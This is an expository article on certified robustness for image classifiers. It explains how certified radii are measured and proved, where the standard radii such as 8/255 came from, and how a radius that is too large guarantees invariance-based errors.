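# Choosing the radius for certified robustness: perceptual budgets and invariance-based adversarial examples

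## What a certified radius promises

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to prove, rather than just test, that small changes to an input do not change a classifier's output. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which score every label and return the one with the highest score. In 2013, two research groups independently found that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an input can make such a network misclassify it. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces an example in which a school bus is labeled an "ostrich" after a small alteration to the photograph. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation.

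Many of the defences that followed fell to stronger attacks. Testing a defence can show only that a particular attack failed to find an adversarial example, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's prediction, whatever attack produces it. This size is called the certified radius, written ε. The proof does not determine how large ε should be, so a person has to decide which changes it should cover.

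### How to measure a change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Each number usually ranges from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale it to between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, added to the first. A norm measures the perturbation's size as a single number.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. An L∞ radius of 8/255, a common choice for small photographs, allows every value in the image to change at once by up to about 3% of its range. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning one pixel of a colour image from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so the L2 norm of that change is √3, or about 1.73. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of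 how much each one changed.

The same edit can be large in one norm and small in another. Here are three edits to a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels:

| Edit | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| A black 5 × 5 patch turned white | 1.00 | 8.66 | 25 |

The white pixel and the overall shift have almost the same L2 norm, though one is a bright speck and the other a faint change across the whole picture. An L∞ radius of 8/255 covers the shift and excludes the speck, while an L0 radius of 1 does the reverse, so a radius can't be interpreted without its norm. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An L2 radius is also hard to interpret without the image size, because the 8/255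 shift that measures 1.74 on the small picture measures about 12 on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

### The certificate and how to get one

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier f returns on the input x. A certificate of radius ε at x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ stands for the chosen norm. The inputs x′ that meet the condition make up the "ball" of radius ε around x. The word is loose: in two dimensions only the L2 ball is round, and the L∞ ball is a square. The certificate belongs to one input. A classifier can have one at this photograph and none at the next.

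*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, frames the proof as a search for the worst case, which is the point in the ball where the correct label's score minus a rival label's score is smallest. If that difference is above zero for every rival, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. The exact search is NP-complete, and in practice its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods for larger networks therefore compute only a lower bound on the smallest difference. If the bound is below zero, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose, and the method cannot determine which.

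One way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.5 and ε is 0.1 in L∞. Each pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit in the network that computes twice the first minus the second must output a value between 0.2 and 0.8. The method repeats this arithmetic layer by layer until it has a range for every final score. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, the certificate holds. The bound is loose because the ranges include combinations of values that no real input produces, which makes them wider from layer to layer.

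A second family of methods limits how fast the scores can change. If a two-class score f(x), whose sign decides the label, can move by at most K (called a Lipschitz bound) for each unit of distance, then it cannot reach zero within a distance of |f(x)|/K, and that distance is a certified radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks of up to two billion parameters for which K is 1 by construction. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all, returns the most common label, and derives an L2 radius from the noise level and that label's lead over the others. The certificate applies to this whole voting procedure, not to the network alone, and because the number of copies is finite, it holds only with high probability (99.9%, say). The vote also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute,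 gives a figure of up to 100,000 noisy copies for each photograph in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

Researchers evaluate a model on a test set by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method proves a certificate at radius ε. A classification is correct if it matches the label of the original test image. Nobody relabels the perturbed images in the ball because there are far too many.

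In L∞, Melis and colleagues recently reported a certified accuracy of 65.08% at a radius of 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. A specialised architecture called SortNet reaches 40.39% at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images also falls, from 79.21% for Melis and colleagues' 2/255 model to 53.69% for their 8/255 model. In L2, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 36/255 and, with a separately trained model, 22.4% at a radius of 1.

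On MNIST, the standard set of grey images of handwritten digits, Melis and colleagues reach 93.98% certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255, with a network trained using interval bounds as part of the objective. Their experiment also shows that a network can resist attacks and still be hard to certify. Another network, which they trained on adversarial examples, withstood a strong suite of attacks on 93.83% of the digits at that radius, yet their verifier failed to certify any of the first ten digits it tried within a limit of 1,000 seconds.

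A method can now certify almost every digit against changes of up to 30% of the full range to every pixel. The certificate, like any other computation on the network, cannot establish whether a 3 is still a 3 after a change that large.

### The true label and how far it reaches

Asking that question precisely requires true labels for images that are in no dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore assume an oracle O in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a function that assigns every possible input its true label. In practice, the oracle is the agreed judgement of human labellers. Many possible images show nothing recognisable, such as a digit smeared into a grey blob, so O can also return ⊥, a "garbage class" for inputs with no valid label.

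With the oracle in hand, they define the size of the smallest change that gives x, whose true label is y, a different true label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

We call this the label-change distance. It depends on the image and the norm, so a sloppy 4 that almost closes at the top will have a smaller one than a neat 4. The changed image must be a valid member of another class, so turning the digit into a blob does not count. Nobody can compute ε*(x) exactly, because that would take a human verdict on every image in the neighbourhood, but a single example bounds it from above. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so the label-change distance for that 3 in L0 is at most 20.

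Two things can go wrong inside a ball of radius ε around an image x that the classifier gets right.

| | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |
| True label | O(x′) = O(x), by assumption | O(x′) ≠ O(x), and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |

A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the classifier's prediction without changing the object, as when the classifier labels the school bus an ostrich. An invariance-based example changes the object, but the classifier keeps its original prediction, as when it still labels the altered 3 as a 3.

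The words "by assumption" in the table matter because standard robustness tests do not check that the true label is unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues state this as the assumption underlying the usual definition of a sensitivity-based example, rather than listing it among the conditions. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a perturbation can turn the image into a different digit, and a classifier that correctly labels the new digit is then counted as wrong.

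Invariance-based adversarial examples need a bound on perturbation size for another reason. Without one, the attack is trivial, because an attacker given an image of a 3 can pick any 8 that the classifier already mistakes for a 3 and call it a perturbation of the original image.

The idea that a classifier can be too stable goes back to Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), who argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are both too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that matter. They built a network that also runs backwards, from its internal representation to an image. They split the representation into the part that sets the class scores and the part the classifier ignores, combined the scores from one image with the ignored part from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like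 the second image but produced exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate of 29.5% was comparable to those of ordinary networks of the time. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on a standard network that does not run backwards.

These changes had no size limit, and Jacobsen and colleagues' definition also covers a network's internal layers. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately use a narrower definition, which covers only the final label and only inputs inside the ball. Their definition is the relevant one for certificates because a certificate covers those same inputs.

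### Constant in the ball, correct in the ball

A certificate establishes that the prediction is constant throughout the ball, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "3" to everything has a certificate at every input and every radius. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is right even at the centre. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction to match the known test label at the centre, but it does not establish that the prediction is correct elsewhere in the ball.

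*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of scoring a classifier h against the true labelling function c, one for each property. The "constant-in-the-ball" risk is the probability, over a random input x, that the ball around x contains some z with h(z) ≠ c(x), so every point in the ball is judged by the label at the centre. The "exact-in-the-ball" risk is the probability that the ball contains some z with h(z) ≠ c(z), so each point is judged by its own true label. Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for the share of test inputs that pass the constant-in-the-ball test.

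A small example based on a result in Gourdeau's thesis shows how much constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risk can differ. Suppose there are three switches, each on or off at random. The true label is "yes" when all three are on and "no" otherwise, and an attacker may flip one switch. A perfect classifier, which always returns the true label, fails the constant-in-the-ball test whenever one flip changes the true label. That happens when all three switches are on (1 case in 8) and when exactly two are on (3 cases in 8), so its risk is 50%. A classifier that always answers "no" fails only when all three are on, so its risk is just 12.5%, even though it ignores the input. The perfect classifier's exact-in-the-ball risk is zero, as it should be.

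Practically everyone uses the constant version because it needs only the labels already in the dataset. The exact version needs true labels for perturbed inputs, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it typically not measurable. The terminology also makes the two versions easy to confuse. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) uses "corrupted instance" for the constant version and "error region" for the exact one. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses "robustly correct" for a prediction that equals the dataset label everywhere in the ball, which is the constant version, though the term sounds like the exact one.

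The label-change distance ε*(x) determines whether a constant prediction is also correct throughout the certified ball. Suppose the classifier correctly returns y at x and has a certificate of radius ε there. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), every image in the ball that has a valid label has the label y, so the classifier is correct on all of them. (Some images in the ball may be garbage, and a classifier that can't abstain has no right answer to give on those.) If ε is equal to or larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image whose true label is not y. The certificate is still valid, but it guarantees that the classifier will misclassify that image as y.

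The usefulness of a certificate therefore depends on an assumption about the data that the certificate does not test. Gourdeau considers this assumption generally sound for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs look nothing alike, but doubtful for MNIST, where a 3 could easily become an 8.

### Three quantities that need not agree

Choosing ε means reconciling how much an attacker can change an image, how much the image can change before its true label changes, and how large a radius the method can certify. The attacker's limit depends on the setting, including who has access to the input and how much they can alter it before it reaches the model. The distance at which the true label changes, ε*(x), depends on the task and the people who define its classes. It varies from image to image, while ε is usually one number for a whole dataset. The certifiable radius depends on the model and the proof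 technique, and better training can increase it without changing the images.

A certificate at radius ε works as intended when the attacker's perturbations are no larger than ε, the method can certify ε, and ε is below ε*(x) for the images that matter. These conditions may not all hold. If the attacker can make larger perturbations than the method can certify, the certificate leaves out possible attacks, though better methods may eventually certify a large enough radius. If the attacker's perturbations can exceed ε*(x), better methods will not help, because a radius large enough to cover them also covers images with a different true label, on which the classifier should change its prediction.

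## Where 8/255 and the other standard radii come from

Some certification methods take a radius as input and report whether each image is certified at that radius, while others compute a certified radius for each image. With both kinds, researchers have to choose the radii at which they report accuracy, and most copy them from earlier papers so that readers can compare results. These values come from a small group of papers published from 2014 to 2019. Some of these papers give a reason for their choice, and the reasons differ.

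### The L∞ values

One of the earliest arguments for a particular radius is based on rounding. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use 8 bits per value and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every value changes by less than that, the camera or file format would have discarded the difference, so a classifier should not respond to it. This argument gives a radius below 1/255.

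Goodfellow and colleagues use an ε of 0.007 in their ImageNet demonstration, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the image to its own number scale. On MNIST they use 0.25, for a different reason that they explain in a footnote. The digits are nearly black and white, and each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes "within a range of width 0.5". At 0.25, an ink pixel at 1 falls no lower than 0.75 and a blank pixel at 0 rises no higher than 0.25, so rounding to the nearest whole number would restore both. They add that people read such images without difficulty. On CIFAR-10 they use 0.1 and give no reason. They had rescaled those images first, so the 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.

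Later papers mostly justify the radius by appealing to human vision. A limit chosen this way is a perceptual budget, which has two versions. The noticing threshold is the smallest change at which people can tell the image was altered. The label-preserving limit is the largest change at which people still give the image its original label. The two can be far apart. For example, anyone can see the grey smudges on an MNIST digit at 0.25, but the digit is still readable.

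The value 16/255 for ImageNet started with a claim that people barely notice changes of that size. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier at values of ε from 2/255 to 128/255, using all 50,000 validation images. At the largest values, their simplest attack made the photographs unrecognisable even to people. They limited the remaining experiments to 16/255 or less because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and because attacks within that limit still produce many misclassified images. They report no test with viewers to support the first reason, and the second concerns having enough misclassified images to study.

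A public competition then spread the range (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, all built for those four sizes. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), a contest limit between 4 and 16 was meant to keep the distortions "visually imperceptible".

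The best-known values, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, became standard through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They made adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, work against strong attacks. They write that the set of allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity" between images, and they adopt the L∞ ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied. They give no reason for either number in the main text, but they do give one upper limit. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats any classifier. The MNIST radius of 0.3 lies between Goodfellow and colleagues' 0.25 and that limit.

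Some evidence suggests that 0.3 was also about the largest radius at which the training method worked. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and training failed at every value above 0.3. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) is inconsistent on this point. One table lists 0.3 as the MNIST radius for training and evaluation, but a second table, of the larger perturbations used to make visible changes for a figure, also lists 0.3 for MNIST. According to the accompanying text, perturbations of the sizes in the second table "would allow to truly change the class of the image", and training against them would be impossible. For CIFAR-10, the second table gives 0.125, or about 32/255.

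On ImageNet the standard radius later shrank because researchers began training against a harder type of attack, not because of perception. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) still used 16/255, following an earlier paper. Early robust training on ImageNet used targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts, which is much easier to achieve in a dataset with 1,000 classes, where mistaking one breed of sled dog for another is enough. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained against untargeted attacks in *Adversarial Training for Free!* and used 2/255 and 4/255 because these attacks are harder to resist. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) also reports that robust ImageNet models cannot withstand untargeted attacks as large as those used on CIFAR. Its own model classified 59.05% of unaltered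 images correctly, and roughly 27% under attack at 5/255. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used 4/255 on ImageNet simply "as per the common practice".

### How a leaderboard fixed the values

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made some of these conventions into rules with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every submitted model. It tests CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models at L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5, and ImageNet models at L∞ 4/255. They use values of ε "established in the literature", which they say were chosen so that the true label of every input from the dataset's distribution should stay the same under perturbations of that size.

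This claim concerns the label-preserving limit, and it is stronger than any justification the earlier papers give for these radii. Mądry and colleagues named perceptual similarity as the aim but did not connect it to 8/255. The smaller ImageNet radii came from what models could withstand. Croce and colleagues cite no measurement for the claim, and *Instance adaptive adversarial training* had already shown CIFAR-10 images with an image of another class within 8/255. Croce and colleagues are more careful about what the test achieves, and call robustness to small perturbations of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

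A leaderboard also discourages researchers from using a different radius. A model trained for another radius is at a disadvantage in the ranking, and a result at another radius has no others to be compared with. *RobustBench* had more than 120 evaluations when its paper came out, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. *RobustBench* covers only attacks, not certificates, but certification papers also use 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

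### The L2 values

The L2 radii are less settled. In 2018, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used 0.314 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* listed 0.5 and 3 for the same two datasets in a table of training settings that gives no reason for the values. A month later, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* described 0.5 as a "relatively standard" benchmark for CIFAR-10.

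*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* gets its larger radii by scaling 0.5 roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in the image. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the rule multiplies 0.5 by 7 to give 3.5, the paper's radius for Restricted ImageNet. For the full ImageNet it uses 3. The paper adds that the exact radius hardly matters, since a CIFAR-10 model trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results. That is a fair defence for generating images, but it doesn't carry over to certificates, because doubling the radius changes what the proof covers.

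Other papers use different radii. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) evaluates at an L2 radius of 2, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests its uncertified defence at 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

Two more L2 values come from certification research, and these have a derivation. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, wanted L2 radii to match the L∞ radii they had already used. They chose the L2 ball with approximately the same volume as the L∞ ball, using the conversion

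ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞.

For MNIST, d is 28 × 28 = 784 and ε∞ is 0.1, so ε₂ is 15.8 × 0.1 = 1.58. The paper checks this against the data. Any two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart in L2 distance, and 1.58 is about half of that.

The reported radius for CIFAR-10, calculated from 2/255, is 36/255. The formula gives this number only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has three colour values per pixel, so d should be 3,072, which gives a radius of about 62.5/255. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out the colour channels. 36/255 is still used as a radius for certified accuracy.

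### Converting between norms

For any perturbation δ of an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand side holds with equality when every value changes by the same amount ε, because the L2 norm is then √(dε²) = ε√d. The smallest L2 ball containing an L∞ ball of radius ε therefore has radius ε√d, and the largest L∞ ball inside an L2 ball of radius r has radius r/√d. √d is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, where d is 150,528.

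| Dataset | Stated radius | In the other norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | fits inside L2 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | contains L∞ 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 36/255 | contains L∞ 0.65/255 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | fits inside L2 6.09 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 16/255 | fits inside L2 24.3 |
| ImageNet | L2 3 | contains L∞ 1.97/255 |
| ImageNet | L2 36/255 | contains L∞ 0.09/255 |

The two CIFAR-10 radii on the *RobustBench* leaderboard are therefore not equivalent. For changes spread evenly over the picture, L2 0.5 is less than a third of L∞ 8/255. For concentrated changes, it allows much larger changes than L∞ 8/255, since one colour value can move by half of its range. Neither ball contains the other, so a certificate for one does not imply a certificate for the other.

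Matching volumes doesn't solve this. To contain the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an L2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255, well above the 62.5/255 that gives roughly equal volume. The smaller L2 ball leaves out the corners of the L∞ ball, where every value changes by the full 2/255. Those corners matter in practice because simple attacks can reach them. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value up or down by exactly ε, so it lands on a corner unless a value is already at the end of its range.

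### How smoothing determines the radius it can report

In randomized smoothing, the researcher chooses the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, rather than ε. The radius for each image is then calculated from σ and the classifier's votes on noisy copies of that image.

Suppose that the underlying network gives its most common label with probability p_A when it classifies noisy copies of the image, and the runner-up label with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change within the L2 radius

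R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. In practice they set p_B to 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the vote has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

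In the proof for two classes, an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The proof must hold for every network that gives the label with probability p_A before the shift, so it is enough to check the worst one. That network has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the shift moves the cloud straight towards the boundary. The label's probability then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

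Sampling limits the radius, even though R in the formula grows without bound as p_A approaches 1. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method classifies n noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α. This bound is highest when all n copies get the same label. If the true probability were p, that would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). With the usual settings of n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81. No image can therefore get a radius above about 3.81σ, even if the network gives the same label to every possible input. Using ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

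The choice of σ therefore decides which radii can appear in the results. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for Cohen and colleagues' models, and each model drops to zero where the cap predicts:

| σ | Cap (3.81σ) | Accuracy at radius 0 | Last listed radius with a nonzero result | Next listed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
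| 0.12 | 0.46 | 81% | 59% at 0.25 | 0% at 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 75% | 27% at 0.75 | 0% at 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 65% | 5% at 1.75 | 0% at 2.00 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 8% at 2.25 | not listed |

With σ = 0.12, the method cannot certify a radius of 0.50 for any image, so the 59% of images certified at 0.25 are not necessarily vulnerable at 0.50. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best model at a radius of 0.5 uses σ = 0.25 and has a certified accuracy of 49%, with 67% on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, their best model uses σ = 1.00, and the two figures fall to 12% and 44%.

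Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 through L2 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the best of the four models in the table certifies 12% of the images. SortNet, the specialised architecture described earlier, works in L∞ directly and reaches 40.39% at 8/255.

Image content limits σ as well. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224 × 224 photograph tolerates more noise than a 56 × 56 version before the noise destroys whatever identifies the class, so larger images allow larger certified radii. But the noise is random, and at σ = 0.5 on ImageNet its typical L2 length is 194, about a hundred times the largest radius the method can certify at that σ. Even if an image stays recognisable under this noise, a much shorter change chosen on purpose may turn it into something else.

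### Scores that reward a larger radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a model by its average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. A higher score is better, and extra radius raises the score no matter how large the radius already is. In 2022, Cullen and colleagues called larger certifications inherently valuable.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that a classifier which ignores its input can get an arbitrarily high average certified radius. If the classifier always returns the most common class, every noisy copy of an image gets the same label, so every image gets the maximum radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With K classes, the label is correct for at least 1/K of the images, so the average is at least 1/K of that maximum. Both the maximum and the average grow without limit as n, the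 number of noisy copies, increases.

The number of noisy copies can even decide which of two models comes out ahead. The same paper compares this constant classifier with one for which p_A is 0.9 on every image, on a balanced two-class dataset with σ = 1:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

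With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher than the other classifier, even though it is wrong on half of the dataset. It scores about 1.9 with the usual 100,000 copies, while the other classifier can't exceed 1.28 with any number of copies.

The score also favours easy images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from 2.3σ to about 3σ, a gain the paper equates with raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. It finds that training methods have come to favour easy images as a result. By a rough measure, the ratio of training weight on easy images to weight on hard ones is 0.45 for plain training with Gaussian noise and 4.28 for the baseline with the best average radius. In the paper's own experiments, discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones beat the best published scores. The paper recommends reporting certified accuracy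 at several radii and the distribution of p_A instead of this score.

Their objection is about neglected images, but the score also gives as much credit for radius above the label-change distance as for radius below it. If a digit becomes a different digit at an L2 distance of 2, a certificate of 3 scores higher than one of 1.9, although only the certificate of 3 guarantees a wrong answer on the changed digit. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius limits the credit per image, but it has the same fault if that radius is too large.

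### The radii in current use

The latest certification results mostly use the old radii. The table lists the accuracies that Melis and colleagues and Hu and colleagues reported in 2026, along with the SortNet result, and shows where the radii come from.

| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy | Origin of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 93.98% | Mądry and colleagues, no reason in the main text |
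| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 65.08% | in use by 2018, in Wong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 40.39% (SortNet) | Mądry and colleagues, no reason in the main text |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 41.2% | same number as Wong and colleagues calculated for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 22.4% | one of four radii in Cohen and colleagues' results |

Some of these radii are more demanding than others. The MNIST radius is more than half the distance at which every image can become uniform grey. The ImageNet radii are small for changes spread over the whole picture. On a 224 × 224 photograph, it would take an L2 radius of 1.52 to cover every change of up to 1/255 per value, the step size in the original rounding argument, and both ImageNet radii in the table are smaller than that.

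## How a radius that is too large creates errors

If a certified ball contains an image whose true label differs from the label at the centre, the certificate guarantees a mistake on that image. Shrinking the radius until the ball contains no such image prevents this error, but Tramèr and colleagues show that, with the usual norms, a radius that small also excludes harmless changes.

### The trade-off

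Their argument starts with an ideal measure of change, a distance that is "aligned" with the oracle. This means that for every image x, all images with the same true label are closer to x than any image with a different one. For instance, every other 3 would have to be closer to a given 3 than any 8 is. If a single pair of images breaks this rule, the distance and the oracle are misaligned.

The L2 norm breaks it easily. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" next to two altered versions. One has a nearly invisible perturbation with an L2 norm of 24.3. In the other, a strawberry has replaced the ball, and the L2 norm of that change is only 23.2. The picture that still shows a tennis ball is therefore farther from the original than the one that doesn't.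 (They concede that the example is somewhat ambiguous, because the photograph contains two objects.)

Let x be any image with true label y where the norm is misaligned in this way, and let x₂ be the nearest image with a different valid label. The distance from x to x₂ is the label-change distance ε*(x). Because of the misalignment, some image x₁ is farther from x than x₂ is but still has the label y.

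If the radius is below ε*(x), the ball contains neither image, so the classifier may still misclassify x₁, even though the object hasn't changed. Covering x₁ requires a radius larger than ε*(x), but then the ball also contains x₂. A classifier that is constant on the ball must give x₂ the label y, which makes x₂ an invariance-based adversarial example. In the tennis-ball case, a radius of 23 leaves out the faint perturbation. A radius of 24.3 covers it, but the classifier must then label the strawberry a tennis ball.

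If the radius is above ε*(x), any classifier with a valid certificate must get x₂ wrong. An error is less certain below ε*(x), where the classifier might get x₁ wrong but might also get it right without a certificate.

A classifier that always returned the true label would be right about both x₁ and x₂, but it would not qualify for a certificate at the larger radius. The problem comes from requiring a constant prediction on a ball, which is why some researchers have proposed other definitions of robustness.

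### What a perfect distance would require

Replacing L2 or L∞ with an aligned distance to avoid these errors would be difficult. Lemma 4 in Tramèr and colleagues' paper shows that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always returns the true label.

The proof shows how to build a perfect classifier from an aligned distance, and an aligned distance from a perfect classifier. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They store ten labelled images, one of each digit. To classify a new image, they measure its distance to all ten and return the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake on a digit. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives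 both the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned but useless for choosing a radius. Any radius below 1 covers every image in the class, so a model that passed the test for every class would already be a perfect classifier.

For norms, misalignment can be shown without the lemma. A 3 can be faded into an 8 in steps that change each pixel by at most 1/255. At some step the true label stops being 3, and the images just before and after that step are almost identical. A 3 in someone else's handwriting is much farther from either image. Every norm is therefore misaligned for some inputs in any task where one class can fade into another.

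Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a related result for nearly all images instead of a few at the boundary. It holds for any way of sorting all possible images of a given size into classes, including the way people sort them. If a class contains at most half of all possible images, most images in it are close to an image outside it. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with 8 bits per value, their formula shows that at least 99% of the images in such a class are within an L2 distance of about 6.3 of an image outside it.

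An L2 distance of 6.3 is about the length of a 4/255 shift in every value, but this doesn't show that 4/255 is too large. An image outside the class may have no valid label, so 6.3 is not a bound on the label-change distance. The 99% refers to all possible images that people would put in the class, and most of these may look nothing like the photographs in a test set.

Lemma 4 also rules out less than it seems to. An aligned distance must order every pair of images correctly, whereas a certificate only needs a ball that contains no image of another class. An L∞ ball of radius 1/255 around a clear photograph of a dog presumably meets that condition, however badly L∞ ranks distant images. The lemma also allows imperfect distances that do better than L2, such as one that ranks the strawberry as a larger change than the faint perturbation. And "as hard as" does not mean impossible. MNIST classifiers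 are over 99% accurate, so a distance built from one would be nearly aligned on ordinary digits. However, it would be least reliable on deliberately altered digits, which are the ones that matter for a certificate.

### Counting certified errors

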